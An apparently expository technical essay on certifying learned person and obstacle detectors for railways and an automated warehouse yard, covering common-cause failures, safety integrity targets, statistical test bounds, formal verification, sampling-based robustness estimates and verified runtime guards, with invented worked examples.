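A second test is meant to show that the two channels in a module are independent. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that led each channel to its answer. Testers then apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical association, to the two sets of pixels. If they find a dependence, they retrain the network or change its structure. If they find none, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent and multiply the miss rates.

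This conclusion doesn't follow, because two channels could rely on different parts of a fallen tree and still both miss it under snow. The test might also find a dependence where there is no problem, since two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the tree. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct.

Gleirscher and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a module that includes faults in its cameras, communication links and voting unit. They found that these faults add little to the module's failure probability, which is essentially the product of its channels' miss rates. Their analysis assumes that software developed to the strictest railway level has no remaining faults. It also assumes that in fog, snow or a sandstorm, at least one channel will detect that its images are unusable and stop the train.

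Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 doesn't allow this use of redundancy, because it accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. The European restriction is reasonable because an unusual obstacle appears in front of all the cameras at once and can make several channels fail together, whereas a broken wire in one channel doesn't make a broken wire in another more likely.

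### Inputs that are hard for every channel

A common-cause failure occurs when several channels fail on the same input for the same reason, even if they share no parts. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two channels misses 10% of the hard inputs and no others. Each channel then misses 0.1% of all inputs, and multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁶. But the same inputs are hard for both channels, so even if their misses are independent within the hard inputs, the chance that both miss is 0.01 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times as high.

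In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the channels' average miss rates,

P(both miss) = p₁ · p₂ + covariance

The covariance measures whether inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. The formula assumes that the channels' misses are unrelated among equally hard inputs. If the covariance is positive, multiplying the channels' miss rates underestimates the risk that both miss. The covariance can be negative if, for example, one channel works badly in darkness and the other in bright sunlight. That is a good reason to use different kinds of sensor, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and laser sensors to reduce the risk further.

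The effect grows with the number of channels. In the following invented cases, each of the train's channels misses 4% of obstacles on average:

| Where the misses occur | Both channels in a module miss | All six channels miss | Undetected obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obstacles, each missed 4% of the time | 0.0016 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40% of obstacles, each missed 10% of the time | 0.004 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
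| 10% of obstacles, each missed 40% of the time | 0.016 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% of obstacles, each missed 80% of the time | 0.032 | 0.013 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

Only the first two cases meet the limit of 10⁻⁷, and the last exceeds it by a factor of about 11,000. Testing one module on 10,000 obstacles would help distinguish the four cases, because the expected numbers of joint misses are 16, 40, 160 and 320.

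But such a test could easily overlook a rarer problem. If obstacles appear twice a day, the limit allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle at most 1.2 times in a million. If they all missed one obstacle in 100,000, the train would exceed the limit by a factor of eight, but the test would include only 0.1 such obstacles on average. Demonstrating directly that the train meets the limit would take 2.5 million independent obstacles with no joint miss, or about 3,400 years of running one train. The claim of 10⁻⁷ therefore depends on an assumption about how often all six channels miss the same obstacle, which ordinary testing can't confirm.

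### Adding a scanner in the yard

Suppose the yard's operator fits each vehicle with a separate scanner that stops the vehicle when something is close in front of it and logs each stop. In this invented example, the scanner stops the vehicle in 99 of every 100 encounters that the detector misses. The detector is expected to miss 120 encounters a year, so

expected collisions = 120 · 0.01 = 1.2 per fleet-year

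Dividing the expected collisions per year by the fleet's 800,000 vehicle-hours gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per vehicle-hour. This calculation counts every encounter that both devices miss as a collision, although some people would step aside. The upper bound of 310 misses a year gives 3.1 collisions a year across the fleet, or 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ per vehicle-hour.

The 99% has to apply to the encounters that the detector misses, not to all encounters. A scanner that stops the vehicle for 999 of every 1,000 people overall might stop it for only 90 of every 100 people the detector misses, and the yard would then have 12 collisions a year. In the simplified table of five encounters, 80 of the 120 yearly misses involve people crouching by a pallet. If the pallet also hides one in ten of those people from the scanner, those encounters alone lead to eight collisions a year.

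The original test can't establish the scanner's success rate, because it included only three misses. Even if the scanner had stopped the vehicle in all three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 63%. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 missed encounters with no scanner failures, which would take the fleet two and a half years to accumulate. Testers could get results sooner by staging the kinds of encounters the detector misses, with people crouching by pallets or carrying large boards. They would have to weight the results by how often each kind occurs among real misses.

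Until then, the 99% figure is an assumption, and the estimate of 1.2 collisions a year depends on it as much as on the detector's miss rate. The scanner's log will gradually provide the missing evidence. If both rates are right, the log should show about 119 stops a year for people the detector missed, and the other one or two encounters will appear only as collisions or near misses.

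## Comparing the result with a safety requirement

With the scanner fitted, the yard can expect 1.2 collisions per fleet-year, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per vehicle-hour. The operator needs to compare that figure with a limit for the same event over the same period. Industries count different events over different periods, so a limit copied from another industry's standard can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

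### Targets in industry, aviation and rail

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level has one range for low-demand functions and another for high-demand or continuous ones. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, lists them in its technical documentation:

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
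|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns match at the boundary between the two modes, which is one demand a year. That is roughly 10⁻⁴ demands an hour, so a function that fails on one demand in ten fails about 10⁻⁵ times an hour.

Each vehicle in the yard has 2,000 encounters a year, so the hourly column applies. The detector alone has 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ misses an hour, which is 15 times the maximum for SIL 1, the lowest level. Using the low-demand column by mistake would put the detector in the SIL 3 range, because it misses 3 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters. A rate in the right range isn't enough to claim a level, because the standard also requires more rigorous development at higher levels.

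According to Omron, IEC 61508 does not prescribe a safety integrity level (SIL) for any particular application. Designers have to work it out from the risk. The IEC technical report *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* lists the inputs, which include the tolerable risk, the demand rate, people's exposure and their chance of avoiding harm. Machine builders often use a scoring table instead. In an example from Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a hazard scores 3 for severity, 4 for how often people are exposed, 5 for how likely the hazardous event is and 5 for how hard it is to avoid. The last three scores add up to 14, and for that total and severity, the table assigns SIL 3.

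Aviation sets limits per flight hour, according to how severe the outcome is. Pai uses one from American guidance for small aeroplanes, which allows a failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, at most once in 1,000 flight hours. For the largest class of aeroplane it covers, the guidance sets limits of 10⁻⁵ for major effects, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. It relaxes the catastrophic limit to 10⁻⁶ for the lightest single-engine aeroplanes. The thousandfold difference reflects a judgement about how much risk people will accept from each kind of aircraft.

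The flight hour can be an awkward unit for something that happens once per flight. The runway-sign warning is allowed to fail 10⁻³ times per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ times in the four-hour flight that Pai assumes, although taxiing takes up only a small part of that flight. On one-hour flights, the same limit would allow a quarter as many failures per flight, even though there would be about as many signs to detect.

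Railway engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest hourly rate at which a given dangerous state is allowed to occur. A 2015 European Union regulation gives two reference values for failures of technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the railway need not reduce the risk further once it has shown a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For accidents that typically affect only a few people but kill at least one, the value is 10⁻⁷. According to Delseny and colleagues, European law also lets railways avoid this calculation by following a recognised code of practice or by comparing the new system with a similar one already in service.

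### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, also sets an hourly target, in this case for random hardware failures. At the strictest level, they should violate a safety goal less than 10⁻⁸ times an hour. A detector can miss a pedestrian in the rain even when the camera, processor and program are all working as designed. Comparing its miss rate with 10⁻⁸ would therefore apply a limit for hardware failures to a different kind of error.

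Delseny and colleagues explain that engineers noticed this gap while revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. They addressed it in a separate document on the safety of the intended function, which ISO published as a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It covers functions that are unsafe in some situations even though nothing has failed, including learned functions that misread a scene. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and addresses inadequate outputs as well as hardware faults and development errors.

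ISO 21448 leaves developers to choose and justify an acceptance criterion. Delseny and colleagues summarise its example for automatic emergency braking. The developer estimates from accident data how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, requires the system's hazardous events to be rarer than that, and calculates how many kilometres of test driving are needed to show that they are. If cars without the system had one such collision per million kilometres (an invented rate), three million kilometres without a hazardous event would show this at 95% confidence. The criterion is fairly lenient, since a system that only just met it could nearly double the number of collisions if every hazardous event caused one.

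### From an hourly limit to a limit per encounter

Suppose the yard's operator sets a limit of 10⁻⁶ collisions per vehicle-hour. The collision rate is the number of encounters per hour, r, times the chance of a miss, p, times the chance that a miss becomes a collision, c. The highest miss rate the detector may have is therefore

p = limit / (r · c) = 10⁻⁶ / (0.5 · 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁴

| | Miss rate per encounter | Misses a fleet-year | Collisions a fleet-year | Compared with the limit |
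|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 80 | 0.8 | |
| Measured rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 120 | 1.2 | 1.5 times |
| 95% upper bound | 7.75 × 10⁻⁴ | 310 | 3.1 | 3.9 times |

The detector's measured error rate is above the limit, and the upper bound on that rate is almost four times the limit. The comparison should use the upper bound, because a detector whose true error rate is well above the limit can still measure below it by chance.

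If the detector fails this comparison, the operator has not shown that it is good enough, but it may still meet the limit. A detector exactly at the limit would miss three or more people in 10,000 encounters about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit, the testers would need about 15,000 encounters without a miss, or about 38,800 with three misses.

If the current detector's true error rate equals its measured rate, it has about a 0.3% chance of passing the longer test, so the operator should improve the detector before paying for more testing.

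The operator could also change the other two factors. With the miss rate at its upper bound, the yard would meet the limit if each vehicle met a person about once every eight hours instead of every two, perhaps because the yard had built separate walkways. It would also meet the limit if the scanner stopped the vehicle in 99.74% of the encounters that the detector missed.

The 99% is still an assumption, and the limit per encounter depends directly on it. If the scanner stops the vehicle in only 90% of those encounters, the detector's miss rate can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, and demonstrating that takes 150,000 encounters without a failure.

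### Whether a design error can have a failure probability

Aviation's numerical targets have traditionally applied only to hardware. Pai explains that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately omit failure probabilities. Instead, they assign each piece of software a development assurance level based on how severe its failure would be, and higher levels require more rigorous work to find and correct mistakes. The recommended practice for fault trees, diagrams that combine the probabilities of component failures, leaves out software errors. Machinery safety has a similar division. According to Pilz, the hourly failure probability covers random hardware failures, and separate requirements cover design mistakes.

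This approach has a strong record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats the industry's claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, the main airborne software standard. The claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software largely did what its specification required, but the specification was unsafe. A rigorous process can show that software meets its requirements, but it needs requirements to check against. According to the National Academies report, a learned component's specification is a set of training examples.

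Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, see a more direct conflict, because they read functional-safety standards as not allowing a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. Conventional software should do what its designers intended if they worked carefully enough, but a learned component can give a wrong answer even after a perfect development process. One of several solutions they propose is to add an independent monitor developed to the full integrity level, so that the learned component no longer counts as safety-related. Another is to measure the component's dangerous failure rate, for which they cite IEC TS 62998-1 (2019).

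Pai takes the second route for aircraft and includes the learned component in the fault tree with its own probability. He acknowledges that this departs from the recommended practice but argues that the component's wrong answers have a long-run frequency, as hardware failures do. He also expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a numerical target for learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed linking the two in its guidance, but Pai finds that it doesn't explain how to derive a model's required performance from a safety target.

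Defenders of the traditional approach reasonably worry that a numerical allowance could excuse known faults. If ordinary braking software missed three people in 10,000 because of a programming mistake, its developers would have to correct the mistake even if the error rate met the target. The yard's developers can't do the same, because retraining the detector on those three encounters may create new misses elsewhere. Since they know some misses will remain, leaving them out of the calculation would mean assuming a rate of zero. The better argument is for requiring both a careful process to remove avoidable errors and a measured rate for the rest.

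### Standards still in preparation

As of October 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition is due to close on 13 November (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft of Part 1 keeps separate target tables for the two modes of operation (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025). It clarifies how artificial intelligence fits into the standard's scope, but mostly refers readers to outside guidance.

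ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, provides some of that guidance. It describes risk factors and methods for using AI inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. ISO and IEC are developing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, which BSI, the British standards body, describes as having the same scope. The committee registered Part 1, on requirements, in ISO/IEC's work programme in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

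In aviation, a joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE and EUROCAE, is writing a standard for learned components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still unpublished when Pai wrote in 2025. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform such work, lists the kinds of evidence a certifier should expect but leaves open how much is enough for a component of a given criticality. A developer who needs a numerical target before the standard is ready has to derive one from the system's risk analysis.

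### Comparison with human drivers

An alternative is to require the new system to be at least as safe as the people it replaces. French railways have long applied a version of this rule, known as GAME from the French for "globally at least equivalent". Delseny and colleagues describe it as requiring that a new system neither introduce new risks nor increase existing ones, but they also quote a French decree under which it requires only that the overall level of safety be at least equivalent.

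The difference matters for learned components because their mistakes differ from people's. A vehicle that never gets tired but sometimes overlooks a person carrying a large board might halve the total number of collisions. It would then satisfy the decree but might not be acceptable under the stricter reading, because a human driver would have seen the board and the person behind it.

The human record is also uncertain. Suppose that human drivers in the yard had ten collisions over five years, driving as many vehicle-hours a year as the automated fleet. They averaged two collisions a year, compared with the 1.2 expected from the automated vehicles. With only ten collisions, the 95% lower bound on the human average is 1.1 a year, and the upper bound for the automated vehicles is 3.1, so the data don't show which is safer.

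Both records must count the same events. If drivers report only collisions that injure someone, while the automated vehicles log every contact, the comparison will favour the drivers. The operator must also choose which drivers to compare the system with. An average over all drivers includes those who were tired or badly trained, so a system could do better than that average and still be worse than a careful driver.

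### Averages that hide high-risk groups

A limit on the average error rate allows good results in common situations to offset bad ones in rare situations. The National Academies report instead recommends that developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios and require much lower error rates where mistakes would do more harm. It concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because they give little weight to rare events.

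In the yard, the measured miss rate by day is 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but at night it is five times the limit. Someone who works only night shifts gets no benefit from the daytime result.

The risk can also fall on a few people. Suppose 400 people work in the yard and the 80 yearly misses of people crouching by pallets all involve the same 20 pallet handlers. If one miss in 100 leads to a collision, the average worker can expect 0.003 collisions a year. Each handler can expect 13 times as many from crouching alone, which is 0.04 a year, or one in 25 years. An operator can prevent this by also limiting the yearly risk to the most exposed person.

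Dividing a total limit among conditions by exposure alone can still allow a high miss rate in a rare condition. Levy and Perl propose a risk budget of this kind, which weights each condition's failure probability by how often the condition occurs. In the yard, a condition that made up 0.1% of encounters could have a miss rate of 10% and use only half the total limit. Each condition therefore also needs its own maximum miss rate, which takes much more testing to verify. Showing a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ separately in each of 30 conditions would take about 450,000 encounters in total without a miss.

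### The cost of false alarms

A requirement that limits only misses is easy to meet with a vehicle that never moves. False alarms therefore need a limit as well.

In the yard's test on 10,000 recordings of an empty path, the detector raised 197 false alarms. If a vehicle encounters 20 such situations an hour, it will stop unnecessarily about 0.4 times an hour, nearly as often as it meets a real person. Across the fleet, this makes about 315,000 false stops a year. At 30 seconds each, they take up about 2,600 vehicle-hours, or 0.3% of the total. But if one stop in a million causes the vehicle behind to hit someone, false stops add 0.3 collisions a year, about 40% of the 0.8 that the limit allows.

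Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false stops. If collisions from misses and from false stops are counted in the same total, the best setting is the one at which a small increase in sensitivity would cause as many collisions as it prevented. Staff may not tolerate that setting, however. If drivers of other vehicles learn to ignore the stops, or a supervisor turns the sensitivity down to keep traffic moving, the tested miss rate no longer applies.

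Changing the setting also requires new test data. If the operator adjusts the detector until it finds two of the three people it missed, the result of one miss in 10,000 is too optimistic, because the operator used those same encounters to make the adjustment.

### Who should set the number

The yard's operator chose its own limit of 10⁻⁶. Levy and Perl argue that laws on artificial intelligence leave most developers to do the same. The EU AI Act requires a risk management system under Article 9 and appropriate accuracy and robustness under Article 15, but it does not set a maximum failure rate. According to Levy and Perl, neither the American NIST AI Risk Management Framework nor the Council of Europe's convention on AI sets one either. Developers can therefore document their procedures without making any claim about failures that a test could disprove.

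The proposal has two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. The proposal compares this with a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Developers then test the system against those values, and certification depends on whether the upper bound on its failure rate is below the acceptable probability. An independent body could repeat the test and overturn the certificate.

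In the first stage, an authority would set the acceptable failure rate, which engineers can't decide alone. This would be hard because a rate set for one use may make no sense for another, and Levy and Perl leave open how the authority should decide. They also warn that an unsafe system could receive a valid certificate if the range of inputs is badly chosen.

The second stage is much less convincing. The method, gRoMA, adds random disturbances to images that the network already classifies correctly and estimates how often the answer becomes wrong. It therefore leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses in the original image. The emergency-braking example has no measured results. Its limit is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, but the test estimates a probability per disturbed image. At ten images a second, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would mean 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ wrong images an hour.

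The example would also need an impossible amount of data. Levy and Perl calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution but greatly overestimates the margin for rare events. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 years at a billion images a second. The exact method needs 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure.

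An authority could adopt the first stage without this test. It would have to set the limit in a unit that matches the harm, such as collisions per vehicle-hour, and let developers convert it into a limit for each component. For the yard, that would mean publishing the detector's test results together with the demand rate and the evidence for the scanner's 99%, because the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ depends on the last two.

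## Proving what can be proved and checking the rest at run time

The yard's detector has not been shown to meet its limit. More testing can only measure its misses, while a proof could in principle rule some of them out. Formal verification proves that a network's outputs satisfy a stated condition for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs. Engineers can't yet write down the condition they care about for a person detector, but they can prove something simpler about the system and check the detector while the vehicle is driving.

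### How verification works

A verification tool takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either proves the condition, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a very small network has one input x, between 0 and 2, and computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

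The claim is that y is never negative. The tool first finds the range of each neuron's output separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. This doesn't prove the claim, because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at most 1, the second neuron outputs zero and y equals x. If x is more than 1, y is x − (x − 1), which is 1. Since y isn't negative in either case, the claim is true.

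Each additional neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools rule out most combinations without examining them, but *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) notes that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

The best-known success is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write exact requirements. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner,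 Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, 13 tools competed on 3,373 problems. The best tool settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 conditions and finding violations of 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. But only 18 problems involved the largest network, and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. The 94% depends on which problems the benchmark designers chose, so it isn't the chance that a tool could verify a new network.

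One set of problems gives a better idea of what proof requires. It uses image classifiers trained specifically to be easier to verify. One of them was right on 83.5% of small test photographs. For 66.0% of the photographs, the tool proved that the answer would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, was right on only 57.2% and provably stable on 35.5%. Across six such networks, 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

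Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and another tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false "proved" may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a violation. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, and this can change the answer in borderline cases.

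### The missing definition of a pedestrian

The lack of a formal definition of a person in an image would remain an obstacle even with unlimited computing power. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a research workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that formal verification often can't handle such semantic properties, which concern what an input means. If a formula could pick out the images that contain a person, the yard could use it instead of the detector.

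The competition's object-detection problems don't need such a formula. Each starts from one image in which the network has found an object, and the task is to determine whether the network would still find that object after any small change to the pixels. A proof covers only small changes to that image, so it doesn't show that the network would find the same object in a different pose or place.

The changes can be extremely small. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems in which a camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A person walking through the yard moves thousands of times further between two frames.

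Another approach defines the images with a second network, which generates them from a few numbers. In one benchmark, these numbers are the distance to the vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings. A tool can then check every combination of the numbers within a range. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a person crouching by a pallet if the generator never produces one.

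### Estimating robustness by sampling

Statistical verification estimates how often a disturbance changes the network's answer, but it does not provide a proof. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) makes this estimate for one input at a time. It needs only the network's outputs, so an outside assessor can use it without access to the network's internals.

Suppose an assessor takes one image in which the network correctly recognises a person, and makes 1,000 copies with small random changes to the pixels. For each copy, RoMA records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then tests whether these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and tests them again. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would be high enough to change the result.

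In this invented case, the recorded values average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the answer is wrong when the value exceeds 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the fitted curve gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. The rule of three uses only the failure count. With no failures in 1,000 samples, it gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻³, which is three million times higher. The whole difference comes from assuming that the curve is still accurate far beyond the samples.

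The assumption can fail without any sign in the data. Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 makes the network miss the person. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 samples include no such disturbance. The values would then look normal and the estimate would still be 10⁻⁹, although the true probability is at least 10⁻⁴. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can overlook a narrow region of failures, so an unsafe system can be certified.

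gRoMA, the method in Levy and Perl's certification proposal, applies RoMA to a random set of images from one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results.

Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input range into ever smaller regions until it has classified all of them as safe or unsafe. It finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks:

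| Share of inputs that violate the condition: exact | RoMA's estimate | Exact Count's time | RoMA's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 minutes | 7 minutes |

RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact values. That is good agreement for failures this common, but one percentage point is 33 times the yard detector's miss rate, so the comparison doesn't show that RoMA can measure rare failures.

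Levy and colleagues also tried five ACAS Xu networks. RoMA estimated that between 0.8% and 2.8% of inputs violated the condition, but Exact Count did not finish on any of the five networks, so those estimates remain unchecked. Levy and Perl's later account mentions ACAS Xu as an example of networks small enough for exact counting, so readers might think the comparison covered them.

The normality test often fails in practice. When Levy and colleagues replaced words with similar ones in 1,821 sentences, the confidence scores of two language models were normally distributed for 82% and 75% of the sentences. When they introduced typing errors instead, the scores were not normal even after the transformation. The average robustness from a sample of 500 sentences was still within 0.2 percentage points of the value from an exhaustive check. But those models failed on about 6% of the altered sentences,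 often enough to count the failures directly, so the result doesn't show that a fitted curve would be accurate for failures absent from the sample.

When the test fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores become normal and marking the rest as uncertified. This is honest if the certificate states the exclusions clearly. But the operator still has to deal with the excluded disturbances, which may cause most failures.

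### Robustness and the error rate in use

Even an exact robustness figure wouldn't give the yard the detector's miss rate. Because gRoMA leaves out inputs that the network already gets wrong, the testers would first have to discard the three encounters that the detector missed. If no disturbance changed the detector's answer in the other 9,997, it would have a perfect robustness score and still miss 3 people in 10,000.

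RoMA also samples disturbances evenly within a chosen range, while some real conditions are more common than others. The method would not count crouching, because crouching is not a small random change to an image of someone walking. It could also overestimate the risk by including noise that the yard's cameras never produce. The ACAS Xu estimates have the same limitation. A violation rate of 2.8% means that violations occur in 2.8% of the input range, with every combination of distances, angles and speeds counted equally. Aircraft might encounter the combinations that cause violations constantly or almost never.

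Robustness figures are more useful for comparing two versions of a detector or finding its weak points. They could also supply one term in a failure calculation if the disturbance is a real one, such as a scratched lens, and someone has measured how often it occurs.

### Proving a simple guard

Instead of trying to verify the detector, the yard's engineers could verify a guard that limits what the vehicle does. They might require the vehicle always to be able to stop within the distance that its scanner measures as clear. If v is the speed, t the delay before braking, a the deceleration and d the clear distance, the rule is

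v · t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

The vehicle must always be able to stop within the clear space ahead. With a delay of 0.5 seconds before braking, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and 4 metres of clear space, its highest permitted speed is about 3.1 metres per second. A short program can enforce this rule, and engineers can prove that the program commands braking whenever the vehicle is about to break the rule, whatever the detector outputs.

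The guard reacts to any object, so it doesn't need a definition of a person, but it also stops the vehicle needlessly for an empty cardboard box. The learned detector is still useful because it can recognise people further away and let the vehicle slow down smoothly, while the guard handles close objects.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) mentions a more general version of this design, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a verified backup overrides it when the complex controller's actions would be unsafe. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the rule for switching to it.

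However, the proof covers only how the guard responds to the scanner's reading, not whether the reading is correct. If a pallet hides a crouching person from the scanner, the measured distance is too long and the guard lets the vehicle continue, even though its program works as proved. The scanner's 99% success rate therefore still needs its own evidence.

### A guard that may be perfect

Multiplying the failure rates of two channels is unsafe because the same inputs may be hard for both. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a different product of probabilities that avoids this problem when one channel is "possibly perfect", meaning so simple that it may contain no design faults.

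Let p be the probability that the ordinary channel fails on a random demand, and let q be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least some demand. If either channel can make the system safe, then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p · q

The system can fail only if the ordinary channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it doesn't depend on which demand comes next. The two events are therefore independent once p and q are known. The result is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the ordinary one does.

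Suppose the yard fences off its lanes and installs an interlock that stops all vehicles in a lane while anyone is inside the gate. If engineers are 95% sure that the interlock's design has no faults, q is 0.05. With the detector's miss rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or six unprotected encounters per fleet-year.

The figure of six a year is an average over what the engineers believe about the interlock. There will be none if the interlock is perfect, but there could be as many as 120 every year if it is imperfect, because all the vehicles rely on the same design. Buying more vehicles with the same interlock therefore doesn't spread the risk. Broken switches and other physical faults also need their own failure rate, since a perfect design doesn't prevent them.

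Nobody knows p and q exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. For example, the designers of both channels might have overlooked that some people cross the lanes on bicycles. Littlewood and Rushby show that an assessor can allow for this with a third number, C, the probability of a shared problem so serious that both channels must be assumed to fail. The bound then becomes C + (1 − C) · p · q, where p and q are estimates that assume no such problem. Even a C of 10⁻⁵ raises the yard's figure from six a year to ten.

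A learned detector can't be the "possibly perfect" channel in this result, because its developers know that it misses people, so its probability of being imperfect is 1. The scanner doesn't qualify either, because in the example it is assumed to fail in one of every hundred encounters that the detector misses.

### Verifying the next few seconds

Some controllers come with a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. In one common kind, the number is negative for every unsafe state and at least zero for every permitted starting state. If the controller never lets the number fall below zero, the system can't reach an unsafe state. The certificate is often a neural network too, so engineers have to verify that it meets these conditions.

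Checking the conditions everywhere becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, but one with six needs a trillion. A vehicle passes through only a tiny part of that space. Henzinger and colleagues therefore verify the certificate during operation, and only for the states that the system could reach soon. If the check fails, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a safe response.

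The check must finish early enough to leave time for a safe stop. If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and a safe stop takes h seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish in less than ε seconds. For a yard vehicle that observes every 0.1 seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to stop, each check would have to cover the next 1.7 seconds and finish in less than 0.1 seconds.

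Henzinger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a satellite approaching another spacecraft. A yard is harder because the monitor needs data on where people are and how they might move. If their positions come from the detector, anyone the detector misses is also missing from the region the monitor checks, so the monitor may prove that an unsafe path is safe.

The monitor also has to account for every state the vehicle might reach, so it will sometimes stop the vehicle for a danger that would not have occurred. *Science of Safe AI* reports a concern that systems designed around exaggerated worst cases could become overly cautious and therefore less safe.

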